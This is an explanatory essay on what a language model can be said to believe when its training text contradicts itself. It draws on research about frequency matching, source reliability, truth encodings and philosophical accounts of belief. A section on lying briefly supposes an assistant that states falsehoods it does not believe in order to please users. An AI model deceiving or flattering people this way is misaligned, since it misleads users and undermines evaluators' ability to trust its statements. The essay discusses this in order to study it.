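# What a language model believes when its training text contradicts itself

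## Language models, contradictory text and the problem of belief

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train a model on a corpus, a body of text that includes a large part of the public internet along with books and encyclopedias. The people who wrote that text disagreed with one another. Some made mistakes, some wrote fiction, and some made claims that were true then but are false now. A trained model can produce any of these claims in fluent prose, and it is unclear which of them, if any, the model believes. This bears on the practical question of whether a model can lie and whether anyone could catch it lying.

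Even carefully edited text contradicts itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia, a standard part of training corpora. Their AI-assisted search flagged 44 as possibly contradicting something else in Wikipedia, and a check by hand confirmed 23. They estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another Wikipedia fact, with a margin of 1.7 points either way, which comes to tens of millions of facts. In one example, a French nobleman receives the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title from 1492, the year he was born. Wikipedia's editors fix such contradictions when they notice them, but most of the web has no editors doing this.

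### From text to the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over many tokens after "The story begins with". Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the output is the whole list of probabilities and that choosing a token from it is a separate step. Aboulalaâ compares that step to throwing a dart at a line one unit long, on which each token occupies a length equal to its probability. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The same question can therefore get different answers on two runs, with no change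 in the model.

A neural network computes these probabilities from the text. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, connected by links whose adjustable strengths are called weights. For each position in the text, every layer computes a list of numbers, typically thousands, that summarises the text up to that point, and the next layer refines the summary. These numbers are called activations. The network uses the final list to compute a score for each token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas the activations are computed anew for every text. If a model in any sense represents a sentence as false while processing it, that representation should be in the activations.

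Training sets the weights by running the model over passages from the corpus and adjusting them slightly each time to give the actual next token more probability. The objective is to minimize the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. Aboulalaâ points out that no term in this objective refers to the world, so a false passage trains the model in the same way as a true one.

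This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and yields a base model, which only predicts text. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes an early workaround, in which developers placed a hidden preface before the user's words. The preface presented the text as a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI agent, with a few questions already answered, so that the most likely continuation of the user's question was an answer.

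Post-training builds the habit into the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on the preferences of human raters or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of the result. This produces an assistant with a characteristic way of answering. In Aboulalaâ's idealised mathematics, post-training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward for that answer and β sets how closely the process keeps the model to its starting point, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Answers with high rewards become more likely at the expense of the rest, but the new probabilities still depend on the base model's.

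### An error, a fiction and an outdated fact

The claim "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" is false but widespread. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) traces it to at least 1938, three decades before anyone travelled to the Moon. Apollo 12 astronaut Alan Bean reported seeing a beautiful sphere, mostly white with some blue and yellow, and no human-made objects. Even from low Earth orbit, the unaided eye generally cannot see the wall, which is about the same colour as the ground around it. A training corpus will contain both textbooks that teach the myth and articles that debunk it, and those articles have to repeat the claim to deny it.

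"Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" is the right answer in a quiz but would be a mistake in a history of London's residents, because Holmes is fictional. Developers train models on massive datasets of fiction, as *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) notes, so models see many sentences like this. A base model processes them the same way it processes factual ones. Shanahan compares the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which should lead to Neil Armstrong, with "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which should lead to the Shire. The first answer is a fact about the physical world and the second is a fact about Tolkien's novels, but the model produces both by computing which words are likely to come next.

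"The Solar System has nine planets" is outdated. It was the textbook answer until 24 August 2006, when the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Astronomers had found other icy worlds beyond Neptune, including Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, and they had to either count them all as planets or adopt a definition that excluded some. Text written before the vote is still in the corpus, and some people still dispute the decision. *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't* (Pearson, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a congressional hearing that he wants Pluto reinstated. In *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet*, the astronomer Mike Brown replies that a reversal would be based more on nostalgia than on science. Both sides agree about which objects are in the Solar System and disagree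 only about how to use the word "planet".

### Sixty passages against forty

Suppose that a corpus contains exactly 100 passages on the number of planets, with nothing in them to show when or by whom they were written. Sixty say eight and forty say nine. Treat each number as one token, and let *q* be the probability that a base model gives to "eight" after the words "The number of planets in the Solar System is", leaving 1 − *q* for "nine". The average loss over the 100 passages is

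−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

and it is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it comes to 0.67. A model that put 0.99 on "eight", the correct answer, would score 1.85, because each of the forty dissenting passages would cost it dearly. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.6 and 0.4. This is frequency matching: giving each answer the probability with which it occurs in the corpus, without preferring any as true. Real training is messier, but the toy case is enough to raise the difficulty, which is that quite different models could produce these two numbers.

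The model might be unsure about the Solar System. It would then have a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 that there are eight planets. The passages would have served as evidence about the Solar System, like the testimony of a hundred equally credible witnesses, and the model's doubt should extend to claims that depend on the number of planets. It should, for example, be only about 60% confident that Neptune is the outermost planet.

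The model might instead be certain that there are eight planets and also know that some people write "nine". An astronomer guessing the next word of a passage picked at random from a library could give 60/40 odds between the two without any doubt about Pluto, because the odds are about what the writer wrote. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this distinction into a new kind of AI system. Before training, software would turn most statements in the corpus into records that someone made a claim, with the source and date attached. The plain form "there are eight planets" would be kept mainly for measurements, proofs and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The paper lists requirements for this relabelling but doesn't yet have a finished algorithm. Ordinary training text isn't relabelled this way, so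 an ordinary model could separate its beliefs from its predictions as the astronomer does only if it had learned the difference between claims and facts from unlabelled text.

The remaining possibility is that the model has no view at all. A ten-line program that counts which word follows "The number of planets in the Solar System is" would also print 0.6 and 0.4, and nobody would say it has an opinion about astronomy. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that because developers train language models from start to finish to predict tokens, any beliefs the models have are about correlations between tokens. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model does not "really" know anything because, at bottom, it only predicts sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan objected to readers who took this as a reductionist verdict,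 since the point was about how to use words like "know". The counting program shows that something without beliefs could produce the same output, but a language model is far more complicated than a table of counts and may still have beliefs.

A little algebra shows how little the output settles. Let *c* be the model's credence that there are eight planets, *a* the share of writers it expects to write "eight" if there are eight, and *b* the share it expects to write "eight" if there are nine. Then

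*q* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*.

The unsure model has *c* = 0.6, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The astronomer-like model has *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.6. A third solution, *c* = 0 and *b* = 0.6, describes a model that is convinced there are nine planets but expects most writers to say otherwise. The counting program has no *c*. Training fixes only *q*, so more passages in the same proportions would not determine the other values.

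Aboulalaâ argues that a token probability is an estimated frequency and "not a degree of belief in a proposition", and so warns against reading 0.6 as the model's credence. If a model is perfectly calibrated on next tokens, those to which it gives 0.6 come next 60% of the time, but the resulting sentences may be true more or less often than that. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises the related problem that output probabilities attach to tokens, whereas beliefs are about propositions, and it is at best unclear how to get from one to the other. For example, "eight", "8" and "one fewer than in 2005" all give the same answer, and the model divides its probability among them.

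Even a model that did have a credence of 0.6 could hold it firmly or loosely. Someone who starts with no idea how a coin is biased, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, should expect heads next with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five heads in eight tosses give 0.6, and so do 59 in 98. After ten more tosses, all tails, the estimate based on eight tosses falls to 0.30, while the one based on 98 falls only to 0.55. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in nine language models in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave each model evidence about a coin, then added new tosses and measured how far its estimate moved. An ideal reasoner would weigh a written-out record of 64 tosses and a summary of the same tosses equally, as 64 tosses. Depending on the model, the record was weighed as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as 9 to 151. The largest models did no better than the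 smallest. Coin tosses supplied in a prompt are quite different from facts absorbed in training, but the paper's conclusion that the same answer doesn't imply the same belief applies to both.

Post-training changes the probabilities of a model's answers without settling whether they reflect a belief. Suppose raters prefer "eight", and its reward exceeds that of "nine" by twice β. By Aboulalaâ's formula, the odds on "eight" rise from 1.5 to about 11, so the assistant gives that answer 92% of the time. If the raters had preferred "nine" by the same margin, the same procedure would have left "eight" with 17%, so the 92% is not by itself evidence that the model has made up its mind.

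### Lie, error or performance

What a model believes matters beyond philosophy because people want to know whether AI systems lie. Lying is usually defined, roughly, as saying what you believe is false. Suppose three models each sample the word "nine" and tell a user, in the same words, that the Solar System has nine planets. The first is certain that there are eight, so its answer might be a lie, or it might be an imitation of the forty writers. The second believes the old textbooks, so its answer is an honest error. The third has no view, so its answer is false but is neither a lie nor an error in the ordinary sense.

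The right remedy for a false statement depends on why the model made it. An assistant that says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon because its training text said so needs better data. If the assistant has the facts right but says it to please a user who is fond of the myth, better data won't help, and its developers have reason to worry about what else it says to please. If it is writing lines for a boastful tour guide in a play, nothing needs fixing. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, observe that evaluators who measure deception presuppose beliefs, since deception is defined relative to them. Without some account of what the model believes, evaluators can't check whether a detector has correctly separated lies from other false statements.

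Existing proposals identify a model's beliefs from its answers, its activations or its choices. The first kind counts as a belief whatever a model keeps saying when the wording and setting of the question change. The second uses a pattern in the activations that separates the statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. The third infers the degrees of belief that would best explain the bets a model accepts and the decisions it makes.

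## What training on contradictory text teaches a model

The sixty passages and the forty gave no sign of who had written them or when, but real text is full of such signs. Encyclopedias read differently from gossip forums, an author who gets one thing wrong may get others wrong too, and some false claims are consistent with one another while others are isolated mistakes. A model that picks up on these differences predicts its corpus better than one that only counts how often each claim appears, so training could in principle teach it something close to the difference between true and false. How well this works depends largely on the kinds of errors in the corpus.

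### Counting

Models trained on two conflicting answers to a question tend to split their probability between them. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) finetuned four models of up to 4 billion parameters on facts with two conflicting answers. On 1,000 such facts, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and Qwen3 gave each 0.37. When the data held only one answer, the models gave it a probability between 0.60 and 0.66. Rewording the question often changed the reply. Across rewordings, GPT-2 XL produced both answers in 48% of cases, and the other three models did so in more than 65%.

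A model can also favor an answer simply because it often appears in the same documents as the subject. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the Pile, the 800-gigabyte public dataset it was trained on. They counted how often pairs of words appear in the same document. GPT-J completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google, when the right answer was Nokia. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. Few of those documents can have claimed that Google owns Bell Labs, so the model was following an association between the names rather than a claim that most of the documents made. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. For facts whose correct answer hardly ever appeared with the subject, the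 figure was 95%.

Kang and Choi also tried a rule that always picks the candidate most often found beside the subject. When the rule and GPT-J chose from the same list of suitable answers, each got about 60% of the facts right. Larger models, including GPT-4, did better overall but still did poorly on facts that the Pile rarely mentions. This comparison is rough because their training data differed. Finetuning GPT-J on rare facts helped it memorise those facts but not recall other rare ones.

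### Guessing the type of author

A model that only counts how often each answer appears ignores other clues, such as the style of the text. Suppose that 100 passages discuss whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and 60 of them say no. A model that treats them all alike can't get its average loss below 0.67. Suppose also that 50 of the passages read like an encyclopedia, and 45 of those say no, while the other 50 read like a page of fun facts, and 15 of those say no. A model that recognises the style can give "no" a probability of 0.9 in the encyclopedic text and 0.3 in the fun facts, which lowers its average loss to 0.47. Training therefore rewards a model for inferring what sort of author it is imitating, even though nobody has labelled the passages.

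In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that this is how models learn to separate truth from falsehood. No author is right about everything, but mostly reliable ones, like the BBC and *The New York Times*, share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can group these authors together and apply the grouping to new topics.

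They tested the idea on TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions to which the internet offers popular false answers. Its creators, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, had found that larger models were generally less truthful on it, though a 2022 follow-up found that the trend reversed in still larger models. Joshi and colleagues finetuned Alpaca, an assistant model from 2023, on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The proportion of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Finetuning on false answers cut it to 10%. Finetuning on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the rise. They acknowledge that part of the rise might come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption.

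To control the training text as well, they trained small models from scratch on made-up arithmetic. Each equation carried a symbol for its author, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 gave 5, and its false meaning subtraction, so that they gave 1. In one corpus, some authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the rest used it at most 20% of the time. In another, every author was right about some operators and wrong about others. The models then had to complete equations that used a fourth operator, by an author they had seen use only the other three, all correctly. Models trained on the first corpus gave true answers, but those trained on the second gave false ones, because the most similar author in their training text was wrong about the fourth operator.

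When a model was trained on the corpus with consistent authors, classifiers reading its activations could recover both the true answer and the false one before it wrote either, whoever the author was. The model apparently computed both and used the author's symbol to select which one to write. It had learned which authors were reliable, but it is hard to call either answer its belief.

### Learning whom to trust

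A model's ability to tell which sources are reliable may affect what it learns from them. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements that gave famous people random nicknames, in effect "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two meaningless strings of characters. One string marked reliable statements, which agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data (xyz was a queen), and the other marked statements that contradicted them. The team then trained the model on new nicknames, with the same two strings but no questions to check them against. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better if their nicknames had come with the reliable string.

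A source's record therefore affected how much the model later learned from it. The effect was small, and among the Pythia models it appeared only in those with about a billion parameters or more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no settled explanation for it. On one test, the model even learned nicknames marked with a new string better than those marked with the reliable one.

Newer work with more realistic documents has found little of this trust. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of training an existing model further on false documents, reports no strong effect from rewriting the documents to cite well-known institutions or from removing every sign of credibility. The documents' consistency and direct reinforcement of the claim mattered more.

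Sources can also conflict inside a prompt, where the model only has to choose between them. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 models whose weights anyone can download. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently favoured reliable sources over unreliable ones, although models that reason at length before answering did best.

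A model's activations may also contain information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier could then use the model's activations to distinguish facts in the earliest set from facts in the latest with about 90% accuracy. But the classifier detects roughly how recently the model trained on a fact, which may differ from how recently the fact was written down. It would help with outdated claims only if the model trained on texts in the order they were written.

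### Why it can pay to separate true from false

A model that sorts text by style will mistake a well-written falsehood for a truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to separate true sentences from false ones without stylistic cues. Their answer relies on what they call the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to also write that the Earth is flat.

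The evidence comes from a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false, and two events from the same article were both false twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence, because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that the workers didn't strike and the trains didn't stop would contain two "false" events.

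The main experiment used artificial examples with four parts: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. "Capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British" is one. In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest the software drew both at random. Consider a model that has memorised the correct attributes and has to predict the last one. If it ignores the statement about France, the best it can do is give "British" a probability of about ρ and spread the remainder thinly over everything else. If it checks that statement, it can be sure of "British" after "Paris", and after a wrong capital it can expect a random word. When there are very many possible attributes, checking lowers the average loss by

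−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

This saving is largest, at 0.69, when half the examples are true, and it is still 0.06 when 99% are true. So the model gains by computing a single true-or-false signal from what it has just read.

In a one-layer network, the signal came from subtracting the attribute given in the text from the attribute the network had stored for the subject. If the two matched, they largely cancelled, leaving a list of numbers that was smaller overall. The network then rescaled the list to a standard size, which magnified the prediction for the next attribute after a true statement and left it flatter after a false one.

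With 512 subjects and 99% true examples, the network memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches. At that stage it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even after a false statement. At about 7,500 batches, roughly a million examples in, a simple classifier could suddenly separate true contexts from false ones using the network's activations. Around the same time, the network began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false statement. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small networks trained on paired English sentences.

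They also looked for the effect in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pre-trained model. After two false sentences, the correct ending of the next sentence was about four and a half times less likely than after true ones. When they shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates true sentences from false ones, the correct ending became more likely again.

In the artificial examples, however, the "true" attribute is simply the one that most often follows the subject, and the network stores it as correct for that reason. The false attributes are random, so no single one emerges as a rival answer, whereas flat-earthers agree with one another on the same false claim.

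### Scattered errors and coherent ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much this agreement matters. Krestnikov used software to generate 5,000 mathematics problems and put each one into the corpus twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, so that frequency, format and topic gave no clue to which was correct. In one corpus the errors were random. For "Expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x", the correct answer is 2x + 15, and a random error might give 2x + 11. In another corpus the errors were coherent, meaning that they followed one false rule for each type of problem. If the rule were to expand a(b + c) as ab + c, the answer to the same problem would be 2x + 5. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on each corpus and measured which solutions they favoured.

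The usual way of measuring this flatters the model. It compares the correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the model finds the correct one more likely. But a random error can take many forms, 12 on average in this corpus. Take a model that has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but can't predict which error will appear. It gives 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.5/12, or about 0.04, to each error. It wins every comparison easily, although it is only matching frequencies. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the software could have produced:

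share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

For the frequency-matching model, this share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.5/12) = 0.5, regardless of how many forms the error can take. A share above 50% means that the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency would justify.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise wins for the correct solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Coherent errors: share of the correct solution |
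|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, the model with 86 million parameters favoured the truth, but by much less than its pairwise score suggests. The smaller models showed no preference. Small models give some probability even to wrong answers they have never seen, so their low shares don't mean they favoured errors. In a related test with no errors in the corpus, the smallest model gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability. On a different corpus, which didn't pair problems with contradictory answers, the preference for truth was already visible at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

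Against these coherent errors, no model favoured the truth. The shares fall slightly short of 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and models give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Much larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, showed the same contrast, with shares of 54 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against coherent ones. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia text, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half the paragraphs. Models trained on the mixture favoured the original paragraph in 46 to 49% of comparisons.

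Models usually favoured a coherent error when it outnumbered the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Pairwise tests are fair here because a single rule produces a single wrong solution. Being in the majority helped random errors less. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency matching.

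### An explanation that failed

Krestnikov first attributed the contrast to compression. Predicting text well and compressing it well are closely related. A model has to memorise random errors one by one, but it can store a false rule in about as little space as a true one. If this were the reason, a model should give the truth more probability when the competing false system is more complicated. Krestnikov designed two experiments to show this, but has since withdrawn the conclusion.

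In one experiment, the software chose at random among several false rules for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's pairwise wins from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48% because the two false solutions split the rest. The other experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a table to the first multiplication in a problem. As the table grew from one entry to 64, the correct solution's share in the 86-million-parameter model fell from 55.6% to 51.3%, although the compression theory predicted a rise.

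The 55.6% is also an exception to the main result. A rule with a one-entry table adds the same number every time, which is about as coherent as an error can be, yet models of every size favoured the truth over it (62.6% for the smallest). This may be partly because the rule spoils only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation. So models favour the truth over some coherent errors, but it is not yet clear which ones.

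How predictable the errors are seems to matter more than how complex they are. In a further test with the larger models, the software picked its errors from a fixed set of possibilities. The correct solution's share was 54 to 57% when the software picked at random, but 43 to 45% when the choice depended on one visible digit of the problem, which a model can learn to use. That drop might only mean the models were less sure of the arithmetic. The correct solution still beat the particular error in the corpus, by 65% to 35% in a model with 474 million parameters.

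### Falsehoods that fit together

Suppose the four-part examples of Ravfogel and colleagues drew on two complete tables of capitals and nationalities, one for 60% of the examples and a different one for the other 40%. Keeping track of which table an example came from would still help the model predict the text, and a classifier could probably detect the table from the model's activations. But swapping the labels "true" and "false" on the two tables would leave the model's loss exactly the same. The model would learn that there are two tables and that one is used more often, whether or not that one is correct. Training alone may therefore give the model no way to identify a consistent falsehood as false.

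The Great Wall myth, the nine planets and 221B Baker Street are all consistent in this way. People who repeat the myth make the same claim, textbooks from before 2006 list Pluto as a planet, and Holmes's readers agree on his address.

Real falsehoods, however, can conflict with related facts, which might help a model detect them. A flat Earth, for example, is hard to reconcile with time zones and flight paths. Krestnikov found a hint of this effect after adding steps to the coherent-error problems to check a result against another kind of mathematics. The correct solution then won 71% of pairwise comparisons in the smallest models and 61% in the largest, compared with 47% and 51% without the checks. Krestnikov didn't calculate the share in this test, so some of the gain may again come from split probability. Some falsehoods, such as an isolated myth about what astronauts can see, also have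 few related facts to conflict with.

A corpus also contains corrections, but a model may not learn from them what their writers intended. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that finetuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can lead it to treat the claim as true. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of the researchers described rough early tests of models on retracted scientific papers. In some cases, a model repeated a paper's findings when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. The cause is hard to determine because the corpus may also have contained copies without the retraction notice.

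## What a system must do to count as believing something

A model may repeat a paper's findings in one answer and say in another that the paper was retracted. Whether it believes the findings depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagreed about that long before language models existed. Some judge belief only by behaviour, while others consider what happens inside the system.

Philosophers class belief, like desire and doubt, as a propositional attitude, which is an attitude towards a claim that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that to understand an AI system we need to know its attitudes. Knowing which concepts are active in it isn't enough, because the same two are active in "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole claim isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has started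 is very different from one that aims to start it. Chalmers also separates standing beliefs, which people keep while they sleep, from the judgements they make at a given moment. In a neural network, standing beliefs would be in the weights and current judgements in the activations.

Whether AI systems have minds is controversial, so Chalmers suggests working with "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this thin sense, even a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70. The accounts below differ on what else a system needs to count as believing something.

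### Making sense of behaviour

One tradition imagines an interpreter who must work out from scratch what a stranger believes. Donald Davidson, who named this problem "radical interpretation" in 1973, let the interpreter see only the stranger's behaviour. The stranger's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of what the stranger says and does. Daniel Dennett similarly holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent is the best way to explain what it does. On such views, a figure of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it could somehow react exactly as a believer does. David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, gave the interpreter every physical fact about the stranger, including those about the brain. Nobody has ever known that much about a person, but Chalmers points out that researchers can know nearly all the corresponding facts about a language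 model.

Some philosophers define belief partly in terms of desire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, that to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if P and your other beliefs were true. Carrying an umbrella, for example, is a sign that you expect rain only if you want to stay dry. Anyone using this definition to work out what a language model believes must therefore also work out what it desires, even though it does little besides produce text.

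Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that being limited to text rules out having beliefs, since people now also carry out many of their actions in text. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and repair programs over many steps, also behave in ways that are natural to explain by beliefs about the code and a plan for changing it. However, the user sets the agent's goal, and its training, standing instructions and latest prompt all influence its behaviour, with no clear order of priority.

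Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. If a small change in wording changes a model's answer, it is hard to find one set of beliefs and desires that explains both answers. They suggest two responses. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or there may be a single agent that has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe. Suppose a model tells one user there are eight planets and another that there are nine. Both answers could be sincere if they came from separate agents, but at least one is probably a lie if they came from a single agent. The two conversations alone can't show which response is right.

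### A pattern of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something, like being an extravert, is nothing more than having a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and reason in certain ways, whatever machinery produces them. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. That person will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair.

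Because feelings are part of the pattern, a system without conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel therefore defines a second notion, belief* (with an asterisk), that leaves experience out. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that P if

- it consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when someone asks about P directly;
- it frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
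- it rarely denies P, claims not to know whether P, or denies what plainly follows from P;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is writing, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

A base model that answers "eight" 60% of the time and "nine" 40% of the time fails the first condition. An assistant that answers "eight" 92% of the time does better, but to count as believing it, the assistant would also have to answer that Neptune is the outermost planet and that five planets are farther from the Sun than Earth. The model with the retracted paper gives the findings when asked but doesn't draw the obvious conclusion from the retraction. Schwitzgebel would probably class it as an in-between case, like a person who knows about both the findings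 and the retraction but has never connected them.

A model can have beliefs* on one question and not on another. In early 2025, ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes told Schwitzgebel that waffles are better than eggs and sometimes the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt, which is correct. But models of that time gave very stable answers about the capital of France. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect a sharp line between these cases, and recommends ascribing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

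### States that represent the world

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske held that a system believes P only if something inside it represents P and helps, in the right way, to cause its behaviour. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two conditions on which theories of representation have converged. The state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information.

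A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually responds to flies but sometimes to bees. We could say that it misrepresents the bees as flies, or that it correctly represents "fly or bee". The usual way to decide is to ask what evolution selected the state to detect. In a neural network, training plays the role of evolution. Contradictory text is therefore a problem, because pre-training could select a state for tracking the planets or for tracking what people write about them. Millière and Buckner say that next-token prediction seems ill-suited to selecting states for tracking the world. Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo have argued that post-training may do better, because it rewards answers for being factually accurate.

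The best-known evidence that a text predictor can represent something beyond its text comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Classifiers could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers changed the activations so that a square appeared to hold the other colour, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the model represented the board and used that representation to predict moves, although later work suggests that it relied on a large collection of local rules more than on a single procedure.

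### "It only predicts text"

Sceptics think that all of this is beside the point. Their argument can be set out in steps.

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, and this objective doesn't reward truth.
2. So predicting tokens is all that the trained model does.
3. A system that only predicts tokens doesn't keep track of which claims are true.
4. Believing a claim involves taking it to be true.
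5. So a language model believes nothing.

Philosophers often cite Shanahan's 2022 remark about sequence prediction as an example of this reasoning, although he later rejected the reductionist reading of it. The weak point is the move from step 1 to step 2, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, criticise for inferring how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Natural selection favoured humans for leaving more descendants rather than for believing truths, but we still track the truth in many areas because it helps. Millière and Buckner call the mistake the "redescription fallacy" and add that the argument ignores post-training, which optimises a model for more than prediction.

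Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. A model that has learned some physics should be better at predicting the next word of a physics textbook. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board although it was trained only to predict moves, and the networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained predicted better once they could classify the previous statement as true or false. This is enough to block the argument, but it doesn't show that models have beliefs. Training for prediction also doesn't favor the truth where a falsehood is just as predictable, as with most of Krestnikov's coherent errors. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no beliefs.

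In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different sceptical argument. They argued that a model trained on text can't learn what its sentences mean, because meaning depends on how words connect to things outside language, and text alone doesn't reveal that connection. Presumably the model can't believe the sentences either. They imagined a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When one islander describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus has nothing in its experience to connect the word to.

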